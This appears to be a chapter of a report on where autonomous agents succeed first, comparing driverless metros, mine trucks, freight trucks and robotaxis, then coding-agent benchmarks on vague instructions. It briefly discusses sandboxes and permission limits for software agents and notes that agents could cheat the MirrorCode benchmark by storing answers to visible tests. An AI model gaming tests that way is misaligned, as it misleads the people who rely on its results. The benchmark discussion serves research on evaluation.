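| Urban trains | Kobe's Port Liner, 1981; the Lille metro, 1983 | 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities by 2018 |
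| Container ports | The Delta terminal in Rotterdam, 1993 | About 53 terminals by 2021, or roughly 4% of world capacity |
| Mine haul trucks | The Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile, 2008 | About 2,000 trucks by 2024 |

A clear goal can't explain why these systems came so early, because the same kind of goal exists on public roads. A haul truck takes ore from a digger to a crusher, and an Aurora truck takes a trailer from one terminal to another, but the mine had driverless trucks 17 years sooner. In Rotterdam, driverless vehicles were moving containers around the terminal in 1993, while the truck that took the same container out of the gate needed a driver. Clear goals may still have been necessary, since all three kinds of work had them.

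Metros can run without drivers while carrying enormous numbers of people because passengers stay out of the train's path. Lille's builders ensured this with doors along the platform edge. The separation doesn't have to be perfect, since Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers or such doors since 1985, relying on sensors to detect people on the track.

A single owner makes the separation much easier. A mining company can close a road, redesign a junction or dismiss an employee who walks into the wrong area. It can also fit every other vehicle on the site with a transmitter so that the driverless trucks can locate it. Aurora can't ask every motorist in Texas to install one. The owner also receives most of the savings and bears much of the loss if something goes wrong, which makes the decision simpler.

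Automation seems to take longer when a company owns the setting but hasn't fully closed it off. The mining company Rio Tinto began trials of driverless trucks in Western Australia in 2008, but its first driverless ore train didn't make a delivery there until 2018. The company owned the railway, but the line ran for hundreds of kilometres and crossed public roads. This is only one case, and the crossings may not fully explain the delay, since heavy trains are also hard to stop.

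The best explanation for where agents succeed first is probably an owner having enough control to keep other people out of the agent's way. But that control doesn't guarantee that workers will accept automation. Ports on the American East and Gulf coasts have fences, single operators and containers with numbered destinations, as Rotterdam does. Their dockworkers' union still won a contract in 2018 that ruled out fully automated terminals, and it went on strike in 2024 partly over automation.

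### Fences for software agents

Software agents can also have a kind of ODD, although people rarely call it that. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment, often a copy of the real one, where an agent can change or delete things without affecting anything outside. Restricted permissions limit which files and accounts the agent can read or alter, and a fixed tool list limits which actions it can take.

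For the agent that sends the monthly sales report, the principal could allow read-only access to the closed accounts and provide an email tool that accepts only the eleven regional managers' addresses. The agent then can't corrupt the accounts or send customers' names to a stranger, but it could still report the wrong month.

A restriction can specify part of the goal, as the address list does by defining who "the team" is. Most restrictions specify much less. An agent allowed to edit only one folder could still make thousands of different edits, nearly all of them unwanted.

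Restricting the setting is in one way easier for software than for vehicles. A computer can block forbidden actions, while a self-driving truck has to detect when it has left its permitted conditions, because nobody can control the weather. But one broad tool can bypass many narrow limits. An agent that may run any command on an internet-connected computer has few real restrictions, even if its tool list is short. The contents of a permitted setting can also change, for instance when a stranger edits a web page that the agent is allowed to read.

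In the delegation condition, a good sandbox mainly reduces L, the loss when a mistake gets through. The principal can then tolerate a higher chance of misunderstanding, at least until someone has to decide whether to use the work outside the sandbox. People might therefore let an agent work alone on "try some friendlier designs for the home page" in a copy of the website before they let it work alone on "pay this supplier $40,000 today" with access to the company's bank account.

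## Driverless freight and robotaxis compared

Hauling a trailer between two depots is among the most precisely specified jobs anyone has tried to give an autonomous vehicle. The shipper names the trailer, the two terminals and the delivery time, and the truck follows the same roads on every trip. A taxi passenger can ask to go anywhere in the city, change the destination on the way, or ask to be dropped off on the other side of the street. Yet driverless taxis entered service before driverless trucks, and almost five years before driverless trucks on highways, which is the opposite of what we would expect if precise goals bring autonomy first.

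The goals of driverless freight and robotaxis aren't enormously different in clarity, since a passenger who types in an address also gives an instruction a stranger could follow. But few other comparisons between industries hold so much else constant. Trucks and taxis use similar sensors and software, several companies worked on both, and some engineers moved between them.

### The expectation that trucks would be easier

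Chris Urmson was chief technology officer of the Google project that became Waymo, and later co-founded Aurora. *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected* (George, 2024) reports his account that some companies switched to freight after finding self-driving cars hard, because freeways are straight and not much happens on them. Urmson called these companies "ill-informed". In December 2025 he told The Verge that the idea that trucks are easier is a fallacy. He runs a truck company, so he has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but events have supported his view.

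Forecasts for driverless trucks were confident at the time. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, said driverless trucks could be a regular presence on many roads within ten years. The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast was that AI would drive trucks better than people by 2027. Companies were more ambitious, and in July 2020 TuSimple, a start-up in San Diego, announced an autonomous freight network that would cover the United States by 2024.

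Aurora also chose trucking for its first commercial product, saying in July 2020 that the market was larger, the economics were better and the service requirements were easier to meet. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public less than three months later.

Robotaxis, like driverless trucks, arrived later than forecast. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Many people in the industry were also wrong about whether trucks or robotaxis would come first.

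### Trucks since 2016

| Date | What happened | Person in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Otto, a start-up that Uber had just bought, hauls beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway | Driver in the sleeper berth |
| June 2019 | Starsky Robotics drives 9.4 miles on a public highway in Florida | Nobody |
| August 2021 | Gatik starts moving groceries for Walmart on a seven-mile route in Arkansas | Nobody behind the wheel |
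| December 2021 | TuSimple drives about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix | Nobody |
| July 2023 | Waymo shelves its truck programme, begun in 2017, to concentrate on taxis | Drivers throughout |
| January 2025 | Kodiak's trucks are carrying sand for oil wells in West Texas | Nobody |
| May 2025 | Aurora starts regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston | Nobody behind the wheel, then an observer |
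| July 2026 | Aurora launches a new fleet that doesn't need the observer | Nobody |

Most of the early runs were demonstrations. Uber dropped Otto's trucks in 2018. Starsky closed within a year of its run in Florida, and its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that investors had shown little interest in the company's safety work. TuSimple left the United States two years after its drive to Phoenix. Embark, another truck start-up, went public in 2021 valued at about $5 billion and sold itself for $71 million in 2023.

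Getting the person out of the cab was the slow part for Aurora. Its customers could already say exactly what they wanted, and the software could do most of the driving. Aurora still ran four years of supervised trips before its launch, delivering more than 10,000 loads over three million miles.

Even after the driverless launch, Aurora put a person back in the truck. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked for observers a couple of weeks after the launch. Trucking Dive attributes the request to Paccar's concern about prototype parts. The observer sat in the driver's seat, but Aurora said its software did all the driving.

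Whether the service was driverless depends on how we count trucks with an observer on board. Aurora counted all those miles as driverless. But six months after Aurora's announcement, Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) described the launch of freight without a driver in the cab as still to come. If we count only trucks with nobody on board, the service ran for a couple of weeks in May 2025, and regular long-distance service began in July 2026.

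Aurora's driverless trucking stalled, unusually, because of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. The State of Texas, Aurora's customers and Aurora's own safety board had all accepted an empty cab, but Paccar had not. Its chief executive said in July 2026 that the company still didn't plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Aurora got around this by putting its new system on trucks made by International.

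### Robotaxis since 2015

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Google's project gives a blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride alone through Austin |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs |
| February 2022 | Cruise offers driverless rides to the public in San Francisco |
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | Waymo opens to everyone in San Francisco |
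| June 2025 | Tesla starts paid rides in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| November 2025 | Waymo begins offering freeway rides to the public |
| January 2026 | Tesla removes the employee from some of its cars in Austin |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

Robotaxis were ahead of driverless trucks at every milestone, so the choice of milestone, which can reverse the order of two domains, doesn't affect this comparison. Robotaxis first drove on public roads with an empty driver's seat in 2015, and trucks did so in 2019. Waymo launched the first unsupervised robotaxi service in October 2020, and Gatik followed ten months later with two small trucks on one short route. Aurora's highway service came four years and seven months after Waymo's launch, or five years and nine months after it if the cab has to be empty. Only robotaxis have come close to use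 at scale.

The main setback for robotaxis was a Cruise accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. The software had misjudged what had just happened, so a manoeuvre designed to make the car safe did much of the harm. The car's destination had nothing to do with the accident.

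Tesla's service should be judged by the same standard as Aurora's. For its first seven months, an employee sat in every car and watched the road, so it wasn't yet tolerated autonomy. By late November 2026, the motoring site InsideEVs was reporting that Tesla's driverless Cybercab was available in Dallas. Tesla's progress widens the lead of robotaxis over driverless trucks, but robotaxis would be ahead with Waymo alone.

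Waymo expanded faster in 2026. It opened to selected riders in Dallas and Houston in February and to everyone in both cities in August. In July it said that anyone could download its app and hail a car in more than ten cities.

### Miles, vehicles and completed jobs

Company figures can differ in date and in what they measure, so the table below compares miles that each company calls driverless or fully autonomous, at dates no more than a month apart. Aurora's totals come from its July and October 2025 announcements and from Aurora (2026), and Waymo's come from its published safety data.

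| Date | Aurora | Waymo | Waymo miles per Aurora mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | 96 million | 4,800 |
| September to October 2025 | 100,000 | 127 million | 1,270 |
| End of June 2026 | 440,000 | 270 million | about 610 |

Waymo's lead is very large, but it shrank by a factor of almost eight in a year, mostly because Aurora started with so few miles. Aurora's growth also slowed in early 2026. Its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put its total above 250,000 miles by January, so it had added about 50,000 a month since October. From January to the end of June, while it prepared the new trucks, it added fewer than 40,000 a month.

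The gap is wider when measured in completed trips. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, so Aurora's 440,000 miles would amount to roughly 1,800 one-way trips. Hubbard reports that Waymo averaged about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. Each trip is one completed order from one customer, but the trips aren't equivalent, because one trailer can hold 20 tonnes of goods and a ride with a passenger averaged 4.25 miles.

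Fleet sizes follow a similar pattern. Aurora had three driverless trucks in July 2025 and five that autumn. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab at the end of June 2026. That month Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

Trucks compare more favorably with robotaxis when the companies are measured at the same age. Waymo took 27 months from its public launch in Phoenix to reach one million miles without a driver, or about 37,000 a month. Aurora averaged about 31,000 a month in its first 14 months. Highway miles are quicker to accumulate, since a truck at 65 mph covers in one hour what might take a city taxi three or four. Even so, trucks don't seem to be growing much more slowly than taxis did, and they are behind mostly because they started later.

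Driverless trucks could quickly narrow the gap with robotaxis. Aurora was aiming for more than 200 of them by the end of 2026. If each drove 500 miles a day, an assumed but modest figure for a truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep, the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a day. That is more than a quarter of the distance Waymo drove in California in the third quarter, about 362,000 miles a day.

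### Two hundred metres to stop

The most important reason for the delay is that a loaded truck at freeway speed is much harder to stop than a car in the city. Urmson compared a city car at 15 mph, which can stop within about 15 feet, with a loaded truck on a freeway, which needs 150 to 200 metres. A 70,000-pound truck at 70 mph has about 300 times as much kinetic energy as a 5,000-pound car at 15 mph. The truck's weight multiplies the energy by 14, and its speed multiplies it by about 22, because energy rises with the square of speed.

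A truck therefore has to recognise danger much further away. Aurora says its sensors can detect objects more than four football fields away, or about 365 metres. If stopping takes 200 metres, a truck travelling at 70 mph has the other 165 metres, or a little over five seconds, to notice and identify an object and decide to brake. Sensors with a range of only 200 metres would leave no time for this.

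Paxton similarly argues that highway driving is harder to automate than it seems. People think it is easy because it is so boring that human drivers lose concentration. But an automated system should be judged by how often it fails catastrophically, and even rare failures are more likely to kill someone on a highway. A system that drives well 99.99% of the time may be impressive in a demonstration and still be useless for freight.

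Robotaxis can also stop for help more easily than driverless trucks. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. A truck that needed help at that rate would stop about once on every trip from Dallas to Houston. Those stops would be more dangerous than a taxi's, because a truck that stops in the middle lane of a highway at night may cause a crash, while a taxi that stops at a junction mainly holds up traffic.

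Minor mistakes also do less harm in a city. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact, however slight. Many errors at low speed cause only a scratch, and Waymo could learn from them while carrying paying passengers. A truck company has to find most of its errors in simulation, on test tracks or with a driver aboard.

The same difference affects how a company can prove that its vehicles are safe. American trucks are involved in fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless truck was no worse, a company would need about 170 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora's 440,000 miles are far too few to show this, even with a perfect record. Waymo has driven 270 million miles, which is enough to at least make statistical comparisons for serious injuries. In its own analysis, Waymo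 reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had.

### The warning triangle

American rules require the driver of a commercial truck that has stopped on a highway to put out three warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. Aurora and Waymo asked in early 2023 for permission to use flashing lights mounted on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in December 2024, and Aurora didn't get a waiver until October 2025. Paxton calls this a major issue in Aurora's rollout.

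The rule was precise, but it specified a method rather than the aim, which was to warn approaching drivers. It was written for trucks that always carried someone who could walk back along the road. A vaguer rule, such as "give other drivers adequate warning", would have allowed flashing lights. The FBI made much the same mistake when it specified buttons for the Virtual Case File. A precise instruction can hinder an autonomous agent if it describes how a person would do the job.

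Differences in state rules also affect freight more than taxis, because long-haul trucks often cross state lines while a taxi service can stay inside one city for years. California, which has the country's busiest container ports, banned tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026) reports that the state's first permits still require a safety driver and bar the trucks from most roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

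State law can't explain much of the delay, though. Urmson said in 2024 that Aurora could operate in 44 states. Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and its large cities are far enough apart to support a freight business, but Aurora wasn't ready to run there without drivers until 2025. The timing depended on the technology and the safety evidence, although California's ban affected where trucks could go first.

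Unions may matter more in future. Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* describes the Teamsters' campaign for a national rule requiring a person with a commercial driving licence in every autonomous vehicle. Such a rule would end driverless operation for both trucks and taxis, however well the vehicles drove.

### Money and failed companies

The collapse of so many truck companies may not explain the delay, though truck developers did have less money than robotaxi developers. Aurora raised nearly half a billion dollars in 2024, while Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October of that year alone. Urmson thinks some competitors didn't understand the investment the work would need, such as Aurora's spending on long-range laser sensors.

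But robotaxi companies failed too. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in 2022, and General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up. The robotaxi industry's advantage was that one surviving company, Waymo, had a very rich parent, Alphabet. Investors also tend to fund technology that is already making progress. When Waymo shelved its trucks in 2023, it already had driverless taxis on the road, while its trucks still needed drivers. Investors' caution may have widened the gap between taxis and trucks, but it probably didn't create it.

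Waymo's decision is useful evidence because comparing two projects within one company removes some of the differences between companies. The same engineers, under the same parent company, worked on both driverless freight and robotaxis for six years, and Waymo reached the public with robotaxis, the less precisely specified job.

### City streets before freeways

Waymo's own cars offer a closer comparison, because a passenger's request for a ride to the airport is equally clear whether the car takes side streets or the freeway. Yet Waymo opened its city service to the public in 2020 and didn't offer freeway rides until November 2025, about six months after Aurora's launch. Freeway taxis and freeway trucks arrived in the same year, which suggests that the type of road held back both.

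Freeways have remained a problem for Waymo, which stopped using them in May 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California imposed its ban on 11 November and said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing in the construction zones.

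As of mid-November the ban had no end date. California will lift it only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

A taxi company can keep operating without freeways. In July and August, when freeway rides were unavailable at first and then gradually returned, Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California, 87% of its April peak. In September the number rose by 24%. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the freeway pause, though that doesn't prove the pause caused it.

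Aurora couldn't avoid the interstate. A trailer going from Dallas to Houston needs it, and a trucking company that gives it up has almost nothing left to sell. Taxi work is made up of many small jobs, so a developer can start with the easiest and add the rest later. Long-haul freight has a clearer goal, but nearly every order includes the hardest part of the driving. Agents will probably enter a job sooner if a company can sell the easy part separately, and this may predict timing better than the clarity of the goal does.

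### Sand, groceries and the business case

Some driverless trucks became commercial fairly early, which fits the precise-goals view. Gatik chose fixed "middle-mile" routes from warehouses to shops and was running trucks with nobody behind the wheel in 2021. Kodiak began on interstates, then turned to hauling frac sand, which oil companies pump underground to hold open cracks in the rock. Its trucks deliver the sand to wells in the Permian Basin, mostly on private roads. Both companies' orders hardly vary from day to day, and customers accepted driverless trucks for them years before anyone ran a large highway fleet.

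Kodiak's history makes an explanation other than goal precision more likely. Its sand trucks use the same core driving system as its planned highway trucks, and an order to deliver sand to a well is no more precise than an order to deliver groceries to Houston. Yet the sand trucks were working in January 2025, while the highway service still had not launched in September 2026. Kodiak said then that it had completed 93% of the claims and evidence in its highway safety case, up from 84% in February. At that pace it would finish in late January 2027, but the company expected to finish and launch before the end of 2026.

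Defenders of precise goals could argue that a clear goal can make driving easier by letting a developer restrict the setting. A developer that knows both ends of a trip in advance, as with Gatik's seven-mile route, can test one road thoroughly and ignore the rest. A taxi company has to prepare for a whole district because it doesn't know where its next passenger will want to go. If this is right, clarity does contribute to early autonomy, but only indirectly and only when the fixed route is easy, which Aurora's interstate route was not.

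Clear orders may also help with profits. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, because the next passenger isn't always where the last one got out. Shippers book freight in advance between known terminals, so a company can often arrange a load in each direction, although ordinary trucks also run empty for some of their miles. American law limits a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift, but a driverless truck can make the roughly 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which takes around 15 hours at 65 mph, without stopping for a night's rest.

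This is why Urmson expects trucking to become profitable sooner than taxis, even though it started later. He told Axios that the country would have thousands of driverless trucks within five years. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora's new trucks cost about half as much to build as the first ones and that the company plans to start selling trucks in 2027.

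The prediction that trucks will become profitable first is plausible but untested. Aurora lost $201 million in the third quarter of 2025, when it had five driverless trucks. Its best-known order, from the carrier Hirschbach for 500 trucks, is a nonbinding memorandum. If trucks do become profitable first, that will show that clear, regular orders make autonomy more valuable once it works, but the forecast that failed was about when it would work.

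In its most careful form, the precise-goals view applies only to jobs that are equally hard and equally risky. Highway freight and city taxis differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't refute it. But people who predicted that trucks would come first didn't usually account for these differences. They saw that the delivery orders were simple and the roads straight, and underestimated how serious a mistake would be at 70 mph.

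### The school-bus rule

The rule on stopping for school buses is one of the most exact in driving. In Texas, drivers who meet a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and wait until the bus moves, the bus driver signals them to go or the lights go off. Drivers on the opposite side of a divided highway are exempt, but the rule requires no judgement about manners or a passenger's preferences.

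Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke the law against passing stopped school buses. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one stopping for a school bus and then driving around it, and federal safety officials opened an investigation. In Austin, the school district counted 19 cases that autumn in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses, some of them after the company had changed its software to prevent this. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software again.

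In the delegation condition, the chance of aiming at the wrong result was close to zero, since Waymo's engineers knew the law and wanted the cars to obey it, but the cars failed in execution. To follow the rule, a car has to recognise the bus, detect lights that another vehicle may be blocking, and keep waiting when the road ahead looks clear, and the wording of the traffic code doesn't give it any of those abilities.

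The violations were also easy to check. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, so the district could count the offences and send Waymo the evidence. Those checks led to a correction, but only after the cars had passed the buses, which was too late to protect any child crossing the road. Waymo already had an exact description of what its cars should do, but it still needed software that would make them stop every time.

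## Coding agents under clear and unclear instructions

Comparing trucks with taxis can't isolate the effect of a clear goal because they differ in too many other ways. Software allows a better experiment, since researchers can give an AI agent the same bug twice, once with a full description and once with a vague one, and grade both attempts with the same tests. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the instructions.

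### Three versions of the same bug report

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that a correct repair must pass. Human reviewers had already removed reports too vague to act on.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every report, keeping the technical terms but cutting the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Suppose a user reports that exporting a table crashes when the date column is empty, and pastes in the script and the error. The vague version might say only that exporting tables with dates sometimes fails. Six models then worked under three conditions:

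- **Full:** the agent got the original report and couldn't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent got the vague report and couldn't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent got the vague report and had to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the original. If the answer wasn't in the simulated user's information, it replied that it didn't know.

All six models did worst with the vague report alone, better when they asked questions, and best with the full report. Asking raised the number of problems solved by up to 74%, which would take a model from 20 vague problems solved out of 100 to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 made the best use of the answers, solving 89% as many problems as it did with full reports, while Llama 3.1 solved only 54% as many.

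The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information that wasn't necessarily in the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of problems when it asked for the file locations and 38% when it didn't. But it asked for them on only 9% of problems, so this extra information can't explain most of its gain.

The rewritten reports were vaguer than most real ones, since even users' poor reports tend to include some code or an error message, so an ordinary careless report would probably do less damage than these did. But the models may have seen some of these projects in training. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps from memory, which would make vague reports look less harmful than they are.

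### Noticing that something is missing

In that experiment, the prompt required agents to ask questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out that requirement, the models almost never asked any, even when the report was severely incomplete.

The researchers therefore tested whether agents could tell when they needed to ask. They randomly gave each agent either the full report or the vague one, made questions optional, and tried three prompts that encouraged asking to different degrees. The table shows results for the strongest prompt, which told agents that asking was critical to success. An agent that guessed whether to ask would be right half the time.

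| Model | Right choice | Asked although the report was full | Didn't ask although the report was vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked about almost everything and Qwen about nothing, so both performed close to chance. Even Sonnet 4's performance depended on the wording of the prompt. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague reports.

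Qwen was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing well-described bugs, so an agent that can write code won't necessarily notice when information is missing. If an unsupervised agent misses a gap in its instructions, it hands over a repair that looks finished, and the principal may not find out until later that the agent solved a different problem.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, but some later ones were no more likely to ask. When Pu and colleagues ran a similar test on coding tasks in early 2026, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

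Developers can improve how agents handle unclear instructions without a better model. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used separate agents to detect missing information and write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system solved 69.4% of the problems in a vague version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent using the same model. The system asked few questions about simple problems and more about complex ones, and the researchers describe it as closing the gap with agents that had full instructions.

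Some of the damage from vague instructions therefore comes from how developers build the agent. In the delegation condition, *u* (the chance of aiming at the wrong result) depends on how readily the agent asks questions as well as on the principal's wording. But these simulated users, like the simulated client in the study of Upwork jobs, were much easier to question than most real users. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) try to make such tests more realistic by giving the simulated users different personas and grading the conversation as well as the code.

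### Deleting one fact at a time

Rewriting a whole report removes many facts at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. Pu and colleagues removed only one or two facts at a time.

First, an AI model divided the instructions into separate facts. It estimated how much harm a wrong guess about each fact would do and how easily an agent could work it out. For example, an agent can often find an input file by listing a folder's contents, but it can't discover what the principal wants to call the output. The researchers then removed facts that seemed both important and hard to guess.

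One office task told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version left out the instruction to calculate anything. Many people would guess that step from the column headings, so the researchers couldn't tell how harmful an omission was just by reading the instructions.

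They had agents attempt each shortened task several times and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** some attempts succeeded, but the results varied.
- **Benign:** the agent reliably filled the gap and succeeded.
- **New task:** every attempt reached the same result, which was wrong for the original task but right for the shortened one. The researchers discarded these.

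The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require agents to choose and use software tools. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 did. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Facts removed | Tasks | Success without questions | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | n/a |
| One | 38 | 60.5% | 73.7% |
| Two | 62 | 38.7% | 80.6% |

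When it could ask the user questions, the agent recovered 13.2 points on tasks missing one fact and 41.9 points on tasks missing two. It also finished with a higher score on the tasks missing two facts. A user who knows two missing facts can help more than a user who knows one, but the two sets contained different tasks, so the higher score doesn't mean that vaguer instructions are better.

The drop from 100% to 38.7% isn't an estimate of how often agents fail under ordinary instructions. The researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts, so the 100% was guaranteed. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. It has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts (1 − 0.5³), so even with unchanged instructions, all three attempts in a second set would fail one time in eight. Some of the drop may therefore come from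 chance failures on tasks that the agent had been lucky to solve before.

The researchers also chose the mixture of tasks, making half outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14%, 73% and 90% of these, respectively, or 47% overall. If half had been benign and only 20% outcome-critical, the same success rates would give about 70% overall. Nobody knows the right mixture for real requests, where people leave out facts by accident, often harmless ones.

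Omissions lowered success rates less on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. The average success rate across four models fell from 91% to 73%, and rose to 79% when the agents could ask questions. This set had fewer outcome-critical tasks, which explains part of the difference. Coding agents can also look for missing facts in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 91% of tasks when the missing fact was about an input, such as where to find something, but on 64% when it was about the goal. This is some of the best evidence for the precise-goals view, because it suggests that agents can find many details themselves but have more trouble working out what the principal wants.

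Stating a detail vaguely can also be worse than leaving it out. In a test on simulated office work, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted a fact from the instructions, but on 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase makes the agent more likely to guess confidently, whereas it may notice the problem when the fact is missing.

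Every question an agent asks interrupts someone. When told that its user was a busy executive, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and completed 16.7 percentage points more of the intermediate steps than it did without asking. When told that a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the gain rose to 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions therefore added only 8.9 points. A user who wants to be left alone could get most of the benefit by answering a few well-chosen questions.

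### How much failure comes from the goal

Agents still fail on some tasks when they have all the facts, and researchers disagree about whether this or missing information is the larger problem. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, summarises a benchmark of 163 software problems, of which 18 agent-model combinations solved 31.5% on average. The largest identified cause of failure was not working out the requirements, at about 35%, compared with 22% for writing the code and 11% for planning. Vaughan gives the example of a report that "the CSV export is broken". A human developer would look at how the export works and what conventions the code follows, while the agents went straight to writing a fix.

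Another benchmark, ICAE-Bench, suggests the opposite. As Vaughan (2026) describes it, agents get an incomplete description of an entire software project and can ask up to 16 questions before they build it. The researchers found that agents lost far more by failing to carry out the requirements they had recovered than by failing to recover requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 38.2%.

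The size of the job probably explains some of this conflict. A repair may need only a few changed lines once the agent understands what is wrong, so misunderstanding the bug report can be the main obstacle. An agent that builds a whole project has many more chances to make a mistake after it understands the request. If so, clearer goals will help most with jobs that agents can already carry out, and unclear goals should cause a larger share of failures as models get better at carrying out the work.

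Recent models haven't solved either problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code against standards written by open-source maintainers. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports from its own experience that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The benchmark doesn't vary the instructions, so its scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from them.

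### When the goal is also the test

In the experiments with vague reports, researchers used the tests to grade the agents' work. When agents can run tests themselves, it is harder to tell how much of their success comes from a clear goal.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR in 2026, is an extreme case of clear instructions. The agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code or using the internet. It can run the original program any number of times, on any input, and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can score its work against those tests at any time.

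The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. An agent could cheat by storing the right answers to the tests it can see, so Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including the hidden ones.

One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast. It didn't strictly solve the task, because the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which involved a rarely used command for editing dates.

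At the benchmark's launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs and allows up to seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the original paper.

The models had probably seen the code of many of these programs in training, since most are open source. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents recreated some programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed to recreate others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have improved them.

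MirrorCode shows that agents can do weeks of work alone when the goal is exact. But the agent can also check its work against the original program. If it doesn't know what should happen when a file is empty, it can run the original on an empty file to find out, then compare the output with that of its own version. Running the original therefore both fills gaps in the specification and tests the result. METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks because the specification is precise and checkable, or because AI companies already train models on similar work. The benchmark can't separate the effects of precision, checkability and training.

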